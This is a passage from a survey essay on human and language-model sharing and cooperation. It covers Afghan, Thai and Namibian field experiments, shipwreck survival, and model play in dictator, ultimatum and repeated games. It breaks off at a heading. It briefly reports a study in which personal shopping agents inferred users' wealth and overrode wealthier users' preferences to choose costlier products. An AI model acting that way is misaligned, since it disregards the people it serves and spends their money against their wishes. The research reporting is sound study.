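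In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms* (2021), Vojtěch Bartoš used experiments to compare how subsistence farmers in the same Afghan communities behaved in lean and plentiful seasons. They were about as willing to share in both, but in the lean season they were less willing to pay to punish people who did not share. Sharing might therefore survive one lean season but decline over several, as people who keep everything learn that they are less likely to be punished.

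Shortage does not always make people favour their own group. Suparee Boonmanunt and Stephan Meier found that rice farmers in Thailand favoured partners from their own village, in cooperation and in enforcing norms, only after the harvest, when they had more money. Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma found that coffee farmers in Guatemala cheated more for their own group than for outsiders when money was plentiful, but not when it was short.

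The evidence on harming others is less reassuring. In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) let herders in southern Namibia pay anonymously to destroy part of another herder's money, with no material gain to themselves. Herders from an area with poorer grazing did so nearly twice as often as herders from a better one. The study compared two areas rather than the same people over time, so another difference between the areas could explain the result. Still, long competition for grass may teach people to see a neighbour's loss as their own gain in a way that a single lean season would not.

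Researchers can't ethically stage a famine to study how people share. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of Uganda in the 1960s and portrayed them in *The Mountain People* (1972) as so selfish that they had stopped caring even for close relatives. Cathryn Townsend and colleagues returned to the Ik decades later and found that they gave about as much in dictator games as people elsewhere. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020) attributes what Turnbull saw to the severe famine during his stay. If that is right, hunger can suppress sharing almost completely, but the disposition to share returns when there is food again. But Turnbull's account is one man's observation, and nobody measured the Ik's generosity before or during the famine.

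### When lives are at stake

Shipwrecks are among the few situations in which many people have had to choose between their own survival and that of strangers. On the *Titanic*, the best-known case, about 70% of the women and children survived, but only 20% of the men. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012), in *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters*, examined 18 wrecks involving more than 15,000 people and found that the *Titanic* was an exception. In the others, women generally fared worse than men, and over the main sample they survived only about half as often. Captains and crew were more likely to survive than the passengers in their care.

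Survival rates only partly reflect people's choices. Men were on average stronger, and more of them may have been able to swim. Crew members knew the ship and were often on deck when trouble began, so some of the gap would have appeared even if everyone had tried to help. But the figures do show that people did not regularly give up enough places in the boats to offset these advantages.

Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler suggested that people need time to behave well in a disaster. Women had a survival advantage on the *Titanic*, which took more than two and a half hours to sink, but no comparable advantage on the *Lusitania*, which sank in 18 minutes. Across the larger set of wrecks, however, Elinder and Erixson found no link between the length of a disaster and how well women fared. Women had a better chance relative to men when the captain ordered women and children to go first,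 as on the *Titanic*, where officers at the lifeboats held men back. The passengers who lived because of that order were saved at least partly by enforcement, so their survival is weaker evidence of what the men around them would have given up freely.

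## How language models divide money

Researchers began testing language models in the dictator and ultimatum games soon after ChatGPT appeared. In the best-known early study, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with records of 88,595 people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that they found the models' play, on average, statistically indistinguishable from that of a random human. Where the models differed from people, they tended to show more regard for the other player. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker also found GPT-3.5 fairer than people in the dictator game. But Ayato Kitadai and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the textbook solution, in which the proposer offers almost nothing.

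Later studies tested more models under more varied conditions. Their results differ so much between models, and between prompts given to the same model, that the early finding no longer describes models in general.

### Offers to someone who can refuse

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose divisions of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 in an ultimatum game where no money changed hands. Each model either played for itself or advised a human user, and its opponent was either a human or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times and also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder.

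| Model | Average offer | Change in offer when the sum is ten times larger | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | No clear change | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 23% | +6 points | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 33% | −5 points | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | −9 points | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | −5 points | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 | 68% | −13 points | 36% |

Llama 3.3's average offer is the closest to that of people in industrialised societies, at about 44% for both, but it combines two very different kinds of behaviour. When Llama plays for itself against another AI for $10, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it offers 91.6%, or about $9.20. Advising a human lowers the estimate by 71.6 points, to about 20%, or $2.

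The 20% figure is rough because it assumes that the effects of the sum, the user and the opponent add up. A fuller calculation, which lets these effects depend on one another, puts the advised offer to an AI at about 7% of $10 and almost nothing of $10,000. If the opponent is human, the advised offer rises from about 1% of $10 to about 34% of $10,000. The estimate for the model playing for itself against an AI stays at 92% of $10, so the gap between that and the advised offer to an AI is larger than in the simpler calculation.

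The models mostly explain generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give an AI $9 so that the AI would be likely to accept. A proposer who gives for this reason need not care about the recipient, so the 92% may not be altruism, although Araujo and Uhlig use the term "altruistic mode" for offers above half. Offering so much is also a poor strategy, since Llama 3.3 itself would accept about 2% of $10 from another AI. However, the explanations are weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in its choice.

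The reply format may have inflated some offers. The prompt described the whole $10 as money "to distribute", and the model then had to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute", so it could have misread the second field and entered the full sum. But the prompts for advising a human used the same word, so such a misreading cannot easily explain why Llama 3.3's offers fell so far.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback makes some models too polite to bargain well. They did not compare models before and after that training. GPT-5 mini, also a trained assistant, made the lowest offers of the six models.

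### Gifts to someone who cannot refuse

Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game is a better test of how models treat the powerless. Polachek and colleagues did this with ten models, using sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and asking for 150 answers in each condition. They adapted the instructions from the experiment in Northeast India, including the advice that the lowest possible offer would earn the proposer the most. They also told the models to respond as if they were human. The results therefore show how models portray a person who has just read an argument for selfishness, which may differ from how the models would act as themselves.

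The averages below give equal weight to each of the five sums.

| Model | Average dictator gift | Range across the five sums | Average ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48–50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43–48% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 20–50% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 25–47% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 13–47% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 13–34% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 6–21% | 25% |
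| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 0.5–14% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 0–10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0–0.1% | 4% |

(The identifiers listed in the paper suggest that the model called GPT-5.1 was GPT-5 and that Opus 4.1 was Opus 4.5.)

The ten dictator-game averages range from giving nothing to giving half. Their mean is 25%, close to the 28% that people give in pooled studies, but most of the models in the table give much more or much less than people do.

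DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a model whose generosity depends on the other side's power. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, it gave nothing in almost every run. In the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more. Only the risk of refusal raised its offers, and its written reasoning shows it working out how little it could offer without being refused.

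Its training for step-by-step reasoning may be part of the explanation. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models which reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, though its detailed tests used a small Qwen model and mostly concerned gambles. But reasoning cannot be the full explanation, because the smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 offered 33% in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, where the prompt contained no argument for low offers.

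Five of the ten models gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues read this as a failure of strategic reasoning, since a proposer who risks refusal should offer at least as much as one who doesn't. But a kind agent might deliberately give more to someone who cannot bargain. The instructions also differed. The ultimatum version argued at greater length that any positive offer should be accepted, which may have persuaded GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 to offer less. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

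The size of the sum had no consistent effect either. Ultimatum offers fell steadily with larger sums in only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had offered just 6% of the smallest sum. In the dictator game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees but 20% of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 answers for each sum. There is no obvious reason to give a smaller share of 2,000 rupees. A small change in the sum could therefore make every copy of such a model cut the share it gives by more than half.

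### Personas and wording

A common proposal for making models more human is to give each one a persona, a description of a person to play. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested this in the dictator game with GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. In each run, the model got a persona with a random age, gender, income, occupation and personality type, and a sum between $10 and $100 to divide. The recipient was a stranger, a stranger the dictator would later meet, or a friend.

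Giving the models varied personas did not make their gifts as varied as those of a human population. Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. Human gifts also peak at those amounts, but in the pooled experiments about 42% of people gave some amount other than nothing, half or everything, which most of the models rarely did.

Ma also tested whether 14 features of the personas and the game changed giving in the same direction as in human studies. The largest Llama 3.1 model matched on ten features and GPT-4o on only two. The models matched human results most often on features of the situation. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and most gave less when they could also take money, as List's students did. They matched much less often on which people give more, such as women or those with higher incomes. The analysis excluded runs in which a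 model got the payoffs wrong, which were about 95% of the smallest Qwen model's runs.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) varied apparently neutral details of the prompt and used no personas. They wrote ten versions of the same dictator game and ran each ten times on eight models. They then changed the amount, the unit (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

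Most models usually split the money evenly, and when they didn't, they more often gave away the larger share. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's chat model gave away close to half under every variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied much more. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. Replacing a short system prompt with the long one from DeepSeek's product made several models more generous, including models from other companies.

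These results are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1 giving nothing in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. Both the models and the instructions differed, and instructions can have a very large effect. In the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues repeated the request to respond as a human just before asking for the answer. This raised offers by an estimated 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.1, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's to exactly 30% every time.

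Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees also reduced its offers in nine of the ten cases, by about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. The Indian villagers' earlier earnings had made no clear difference to how much they offered. One would expect a richer giver to be at least as generous, since each rupee matters less to her.

If a model has a prosocial disposition, its giving should stay the same when the task changes in ways that don't affect anyone's welfare. Gemini 2.0 Flash's giving changes anyway, so its gifts are poor evidence of such a disposition, however large they are. Claude 3 Haiku always splits the money evenly, which is consistent with a prosocial disposition but also with a fixed habit of answering "half".

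### Tests on more recent models

Most of this evidence concerns models at least a year old. There are fewer recent tests, and they do not show models becoming more like humans. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, from August 2026, no model's gifts in the dictator game matched the human pattern.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with goods instead of money. The model is one of four pirates dividing ten items, such as a diamond and a barrel of rum, and is told what each item is worth to it. In some versions the researchers asked whether its share was acceptable, and in others whether it wanted to swap its bundle for another pirate's. They had asked 150 people the same questions.

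The models almost never accepted swaps that would cost them a little but help another pirate much more, such as losing $5 to make the other pirate $40 better off. People sometimes accept such swaps. The models were more willing than people to accept swaps that benefited both sides. In Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, by contrast, models made even splits and large gifts. One possible reason for the difference is that a model in a dictator game is asked to divide a sum, which brings fairness to mind, while a model offered a swap is asked whether it wants to exchange what it has for something it values less. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that the written reasoning of the models they examined depended heavily on how the question was put.

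GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. Both figures are low partly because people disagree with one another, which makes any one person's answer hard to predict. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that more capable models are closer to people in how they judge shares.

The newest models in this literature are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) tested in a hold-up game. In this game, a seller decides whether to adapt a product to one buyer, who may then be able to exploit the seller's commitment. The game tests trust and contracts, so it does not show how either model would treat a powerless stranger. But under most conditions, every game ended the same way, so the uniformity seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5's gifts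 apparently persists in newer models, at least in this setting.

### What a choice shows when the chooser owns nothing

A basic objection to all these experiments is that a model gives up nothing it could have used when it offers money, so its offer cannot be proof of altruism.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows what goes missing. Let w be the weight that the chooser puts on its own payoff. For a gift of g out of 100, up to an even split, its utility is

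U(g) = w(100 − g) − β(100 − 2g)

The chooser splits evenly if β is greater than w/2. When w is 1, the threshold is the familiar one half, but when w is zero, any β above zero is enough. A model with w at zero could therefore split evenly with a concern for fairness so weak that a cost of one cent would outweigh it.

The objection applies equally to selfish answers. If w and β are both zero, the model is indifferent between all divisions, and its answer may depend on what the prompt suggests. When DeepSeek-R1 left recipients with nothing, it may have been playing a role in which it was told that low offers earn more, so the result doesn't prove greed.

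Hypothetical choices are some evidence of how people behave. When the Czech students imagined dividing about $1, their average gift nearly matched the real gifts in pooled experiments. But those students knew from experience what money was worth to them and could imagine doing without it. A model knows how people describe losing money, which may be enough to predict a typical answer, but the model would lose nothing itself by giving money away.

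Some researchers try to give the model a stake in the outcome. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a gambling experiment in which a model plays for tokens. In some versions, the prompt links the final number of tokens to extra computer processors for the recipient, which would help it complete future tasks. In others, it links them to stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or to money for a human at $10 a token. The same method could be used to study sharing, but it would be an improvement only if the model believed the prompt and wanted the reward, and both are difficult to check. A model that gave away processors might be generous or might have no use for them.

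Even so, choices in which a model loses nothing can help answer the narrower questions of how it divides money by default and which circumstances change that division. The default matters once someone connects the model to a real account, because the recipient benefits from the money whether or not the sender lost anything. Llama 3.3's shift from 92% to 20% suggests that a user's interests can lead the model to withhold most of what it would otherwise give, even though it loses nothing either way.

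Such findings may not carry over to other situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, then had the same models play three games in which private and common interests conflict. The preferences from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in another, so the models were not behaving at random. The standard tests seem to miss something that matters when several aims compete, as they would for an agent that could help a stranger only by falling short of its own goal.

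### Who pays when a model is generous

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, the user pays for any money the agent gives away. Suppose a client asks an agent to divide $1,000 with a supplier. The client keeps $80 if the agent offers 92%, as Llama 3.3 did when playing for itself, and $800 if it offers 20%. People would call a human adviser careless or dishonest for giving away 92% of a client's money, so the lower offer may reflect loyalty to the user rather than indifference to the supplier.

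Low offers can hurt the user too. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a human responder refuses any offer below 25%. If so, a user who followed Gemma's advice when making an offer to another person would always be refused, and both would get nothing. GPT-5 mini's advice would lose its user about 92% of the money a better offer could have secured, with no gain to the responder.

Developers have a commercial reason to correct both errors. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that habits such as openness, agreeableness and eagerness to reach consensus suit a general assistant but make an agent easy to exploit when it negotiates for a user. The paper proposes training agents to disclose information selectively and to walk away from bad deals. This training would protect users from aggressive opponents, but it could also make agents harder on weak ones unless it taught them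 to tell the two apart.

An agent that spends more of a user's money is not necessarily being generous. In 325,000 experiments with 13 models, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that personal agents inferred how wealthy their users were and changed their shopping recommendations accordingly. In most cases they overrode the preferences of wealthier users and chose more expensive products, and the extra money did not go to anyone in need.

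Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people want from a language model that divides money for someone else. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game. Half the participants read that a person had made the decision, and the others read that a person had left it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion.

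Participants rated an even split of the £10 as the most appropriate for both a person and a model. But they judged the model more harshly than the person for every gift from nothing to £7, especially for gifts below half. On a scale from −1 to 1, a gift of £4 scored about 0.21 lower when it came from a model. Nearly twice as many people thought that giving away the whole £10 was most appropriate for a model as for a person.

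This could mean that people hold models to a higher standard of generosity, but the even split also scored 0.20 lower when a model chose it. Much of the difference may therefore reflect unease about letting a machine make such decisions at all. In a second experiment, which used the ultimatum game, 1,505 Americans found it no less appropriate for a model than for a person to refuse an offer on someone's behalf. People seem more comfortable with a model that protects a person's share than with one that decides how much a stranger gets.

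Participants in both experiments rated other people's decisions and had no money of their own at stake in the split. An owner whose own money was at stake might prefer an agent that kept more than half, and the recipient would have no say.

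## Whether models follow the situation or a familiar experiment

A model that plays a classic game as people do may only be repeating a published result. Teo argues for a version of this idea in which people start from the textbook solution and depart from it because they cannot work everything out. A model reproduces the solution from its training text, so its choices should not depart from it in the way people's do.

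The prediction fits DeepSeek-R1, which left dictator-game recipients with nothing, but not the many models that split the money evenly. Teo's own survey of earlier experiments includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook solution is to defect. The literature describes both how people play and how a rational player should, so a model could recall either.

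Bin Tareaf's test for recall, in which the remembered answer loses points, is part of SILICA. SILICA is a set of five classic experiments for groups of model agents, and each experiment is paired with published human results. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, completed 9,115 runs in total.

### The first round and the last

SILICA's public goods game is the four-player version from the opening section, played over ten rounds. A player who contributes c of her 20 points, when the whole group contributes T, earns

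payoff = 20 − c + 0.4 × T

This gives the payoffs described there of 32 each if all four players contribute everything (T = 80) and 44 for a lone free-rider (T = 60). Each point a player contributes lowers her own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2.

People typically start by contributing about half their points and are down to about 15% by the tenth round. Many of them contribute only if others do, and aim a little below what the others gave, so contributions fall. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's first-round contributions, but none matched the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, with Gemma 2's contributions rising from 50% to 99%. Three ended at the level where they started, and only Qwen3-32B, which started at just 15%, contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that contributes when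 others do fell from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern.

The models may have matched people in the first round by recalling the experiment, but half is also an obvious answer for a model with no particular view of the game. In later rounds the models were more generous than people, which suggests that they are poor copies of people but not that they are poor partners. However, each model played only with copies of itself. A model that always contributes will do well there, and the result does not show what it would do with partners who kept their points.

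In another version, players could spend 1 point to remove 3 from someone else. In the human experiment that SILICA uses for comparison, this option raised contributions because free-riders stood to lose points. Among the nine models that allowed a comparison, it lowered final contributions in four, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished. Punishment may have reduced contributions, but falling contributions could also have led to more punishment.

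### When refusing pays 40 points

The most informative test uses the ultimatum game with 100 points. Refusing normally leaves a responder with nothing, but people still tend to refuse offers below about 30. Bin Tareaf changed one rule so that refusing gave the responder 40 points. To get the most points, a responder should now refuse any offer below 40, but one that repeats the usual human behaviour will still accept offers in the thirties.

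| Offer | Usual human response in the ordinary game | Response that earns most when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 37 | Accept | Refuse |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between 30 and 40 points distinguish the two explanations. In the original design, each model both made and answered the offers, and seven of the nine models never faced one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each. The models answered them under both the ordinary rule and the new one.

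Only R1-Distill, a small model trained for step-by-step reasoning, put its threshold in the right place. It refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three never had a clear threshold under the new rule. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even offers of 10 points when it would have received 40 by refusing.

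Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which lost it 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised threshold, because people stop refusing offers at roughly 30. But the model had no such threshold in the ordinary game, where the human result was found and recall should have been easiest. It may instead have been responding to the new payoff, but inaccurately.

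The same model's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of recall. In one version, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a familiar tactic in the ordinary game, because the other player can no longer retaliate, but here it only lowered the model's score. The models' answers when asked whether they recognised an experiment did not help predict which of them would behave like this.

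### The order of the options

Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two options in the opposite order, its cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's fell by 40. Neither the payoffs nor the wording of the options had changed, so concern for the other player cannot explain the difference.

Such large effects were unusual. Changing only how the information was presented had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content of the prompt, such as by giving the agent a selfish persona or describing the choice in moral terms, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Still, if a study always lists "cooperate" first, researchers can't tell whether a model prefers cooperation or the first option. Randomising the order removes this bias from the average, but the model's choice in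 any one case may still depend on the order.

Bin Tareaf says the results support only exploratory claims. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems. The main runs used one plain persona style, although separate runs varied it. R1-Distill, the only model trained for reasoning, completed only some of the tests. The human comparisons come mostly from students in Western countries, and some come from a single experiment. Bin Tareaf also worked alone, and no independent analyst checked the code.

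One of the content changes, an instruction to reason step by step before answering, cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation from 100% to about 1%. The latest models generally reason at length before they act, so it matters a great deal whether this effect is typical.

### Early evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning from four developers. In their public goods game, each of four players either kept an endowment or put it into a pool that was doubled and shared equally. They ran each game 100 times.

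| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Contributed to the pool | Average dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

The first three rows compare separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. The last row compares one model with a feature switched off and on. Its contributions barely changed, but its gift in the dictator game fell by nearly a quarter.

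Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with 15, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than from reasoning itself.

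Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and still received a share of the pool. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. A few free-riders can thus change how more generous models behave, as they do in human groups.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each, and in every round chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Ordinary models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, and reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6. People in the experiment they based the game on contributed 18.3. The model o1-mini contributed the least, giving 5 tokens or fewer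 in 69% of its decisions.

However, the average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, so the increase is uncertain, but it is the opposite of what the paper's title would suggest. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often.

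### Later tests

Newer studies do not find that reasoning generally reduces cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and randomised both the labels and the order of the options. Switching on reasoning barely changed how often two of the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 39.8% to 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%).

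Results varied far more between models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models. But the smaller models played mostly against one another, while the most advanced played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, so some of the gap may reflect their opponents. The comparisons with reasoning on and off do not have this problem, because both versions faced the same opponents.

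de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared three older models with three newer reasoning models over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The older ones cooperated in 43% to 57% of rounds and the newer ones in 52% to 57%, so the reasoning models were no less cooperative overall.

They also tried a "harmony game", which looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting always lowers both players' payoffs. The older models still defected about 40% of the time, often to match the move they predicted from the other player, while the reasoning models cooperated every time. The reasoning models also differ from the older ones in training and size, but the result resembles R1-Distill's success in the ultimatum game, where the reasoning-trained model was the one that played as the altered payoffs required.

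If reasoning mainly makes models better at following payoffs, that would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Keeping one's points always earns more in a single public goods game, but cooperating can earn more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often calculated the payoff from a single turn and defected. When the prompt drew attention to the long run, the models kept cooperating with generous partners.

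The game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* was repeated too, so repetition alone is not enough. In a full group of seven, a player got back only 0.23 tokens for each token she contributed. The players' labels also changed every round, which made it hard to reward a particular contributor later. A reasoning model that predicted little repayment would have had less reason to contribute.

Selfish instructions can produce the same outcome without any reasoning. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models always defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. But their instructions were to pursue selfish goals, which made defecting the correct choice. They cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that paid players for cooperating, or hand their decision to a mediator. These arrangements suit players who each have something to offer, so they would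 not help a recipient with nothing to trade.

Earlier stages of post-training seem to matter as well. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed seven families of small open-weight models through training, with copies of each model playing together for 200 rounds. In a public goods game with the same 0.4 return as Bin Tareaf's, base models contributed 57% of the time. This fell to 34% after training on example answers, and only slightly further, to 31%, after training on preferences or rewards.

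The base models may have contributed more because they were less sensitive to the cost of contributing, rather than because they were kinder. When the return from each contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4, their rate of contribution fell only from 60% to 57%, while that of the models trained on examples fell from 43% to 34%.

Training also changed how the models responded to earlier rounds. Seeing the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation across six games by about 1 percentage point in base models, but by 8 after training on examples and 11 after the final stage. Such a decline can occur without explicit reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a game in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 97% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma 3 stayed at 100% throughout.

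Payoffs cannot explain every failure to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini still withheld help. Both began to use the language of trade, although the task involved no market, and o3's private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". Such reasoning is only weak evidence of motive. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly, mostly because it was not competent enough at the task.

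The dictator game is the closest of these games to the treatment of the powerless. In all four of Li and Shirado's comparisons using this game, models gave less with reasoning. This brought their average gifts closer to the human average of 28%, which DeepSeek-R1 matched almost exactly. But people's gifts vary widely, while R1's had a standard deviation of only about four percentage points.

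## How models treat partners who defect, differ from them or cannot repay

The term "non-reciprocating" covers people in different positions. A neighbour who borrows tools but never lends any could repay and chooses not to. A newcomer with unfamiliar customs might repay, but nobody can tell yet. A baby has nothing to repay with. Someone who stops lending to the neighbour may only be refusing to be exploited, and could still be generous to the baby. A test with one of these partners therefore doesn't show how a model would treat the others.

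### When a partner defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested how models respond when a partner defects. Two players chose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each received 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector received 10 and the other player nothing. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

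| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3–10 | Player's points | Program's points | Models with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 72 | 82 | Llama 2, text-davinci-002 |
| Tit for tat (copy the partner's last move) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 74 | 74 | text-davinci-003 |
| Grim trigger (defect for good after any defection) | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 90 | 10 | GPT-4 |

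GPT-4 never cooperated again. This earned it the most points, but only because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. If the program had played tit for tat after its first move, GPT-4's strategy would have earned 50 points, while always cooperating would have earned 72.

GPT-4 stayed unforgiving under nearly all the changes of wording, labels and units that Akata and colleagues tried. It did start cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, from round 3 according to the 2023 version of the paper. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, taking the extra points because the other player would cooperate whatever it did.

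Another program cooperated in every round and never punished defection, so it is a better stand-in for a defenceless partner. GPT-4 cooperated with it in all ten rounds. Text-davinci-003, which had forgiven the single defection, defected against it in nine of the ten rounds and won by 98 points to 8. In these models, forgiving a wrong and sparing a partner who can't retaliate seem to be separate tendencies. The evidence is thin, though, because the models always gave their most likely answer and each pairing amounts to a single ten-round game.

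Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more forgiveness. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and ran each game 100 times. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave programs that defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated with a program that never defected, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with any other. The models lost points by forgiving these programs, since nothing a player did could make a random program cooperate more.

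Some of the apparent forgiveness was probably a failure to keep track of the game. Against a program that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. When it could see the whole history of the game, it gradually resumed cooperating, and did so every time after round 50. It kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds. Fontana and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts and favoured positive words such as "cooperate".

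Newer models respond strongly to what a partner has just done. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% and 0.3% of the time. The low rates after a defection are not enough to support Affonso's description of the Gemini models as grudge-holders, because a tit-for-tat player also never cooperates right after a defection, but does so again as soon as its partner cooperates.

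### When a partner is like or unlike the model

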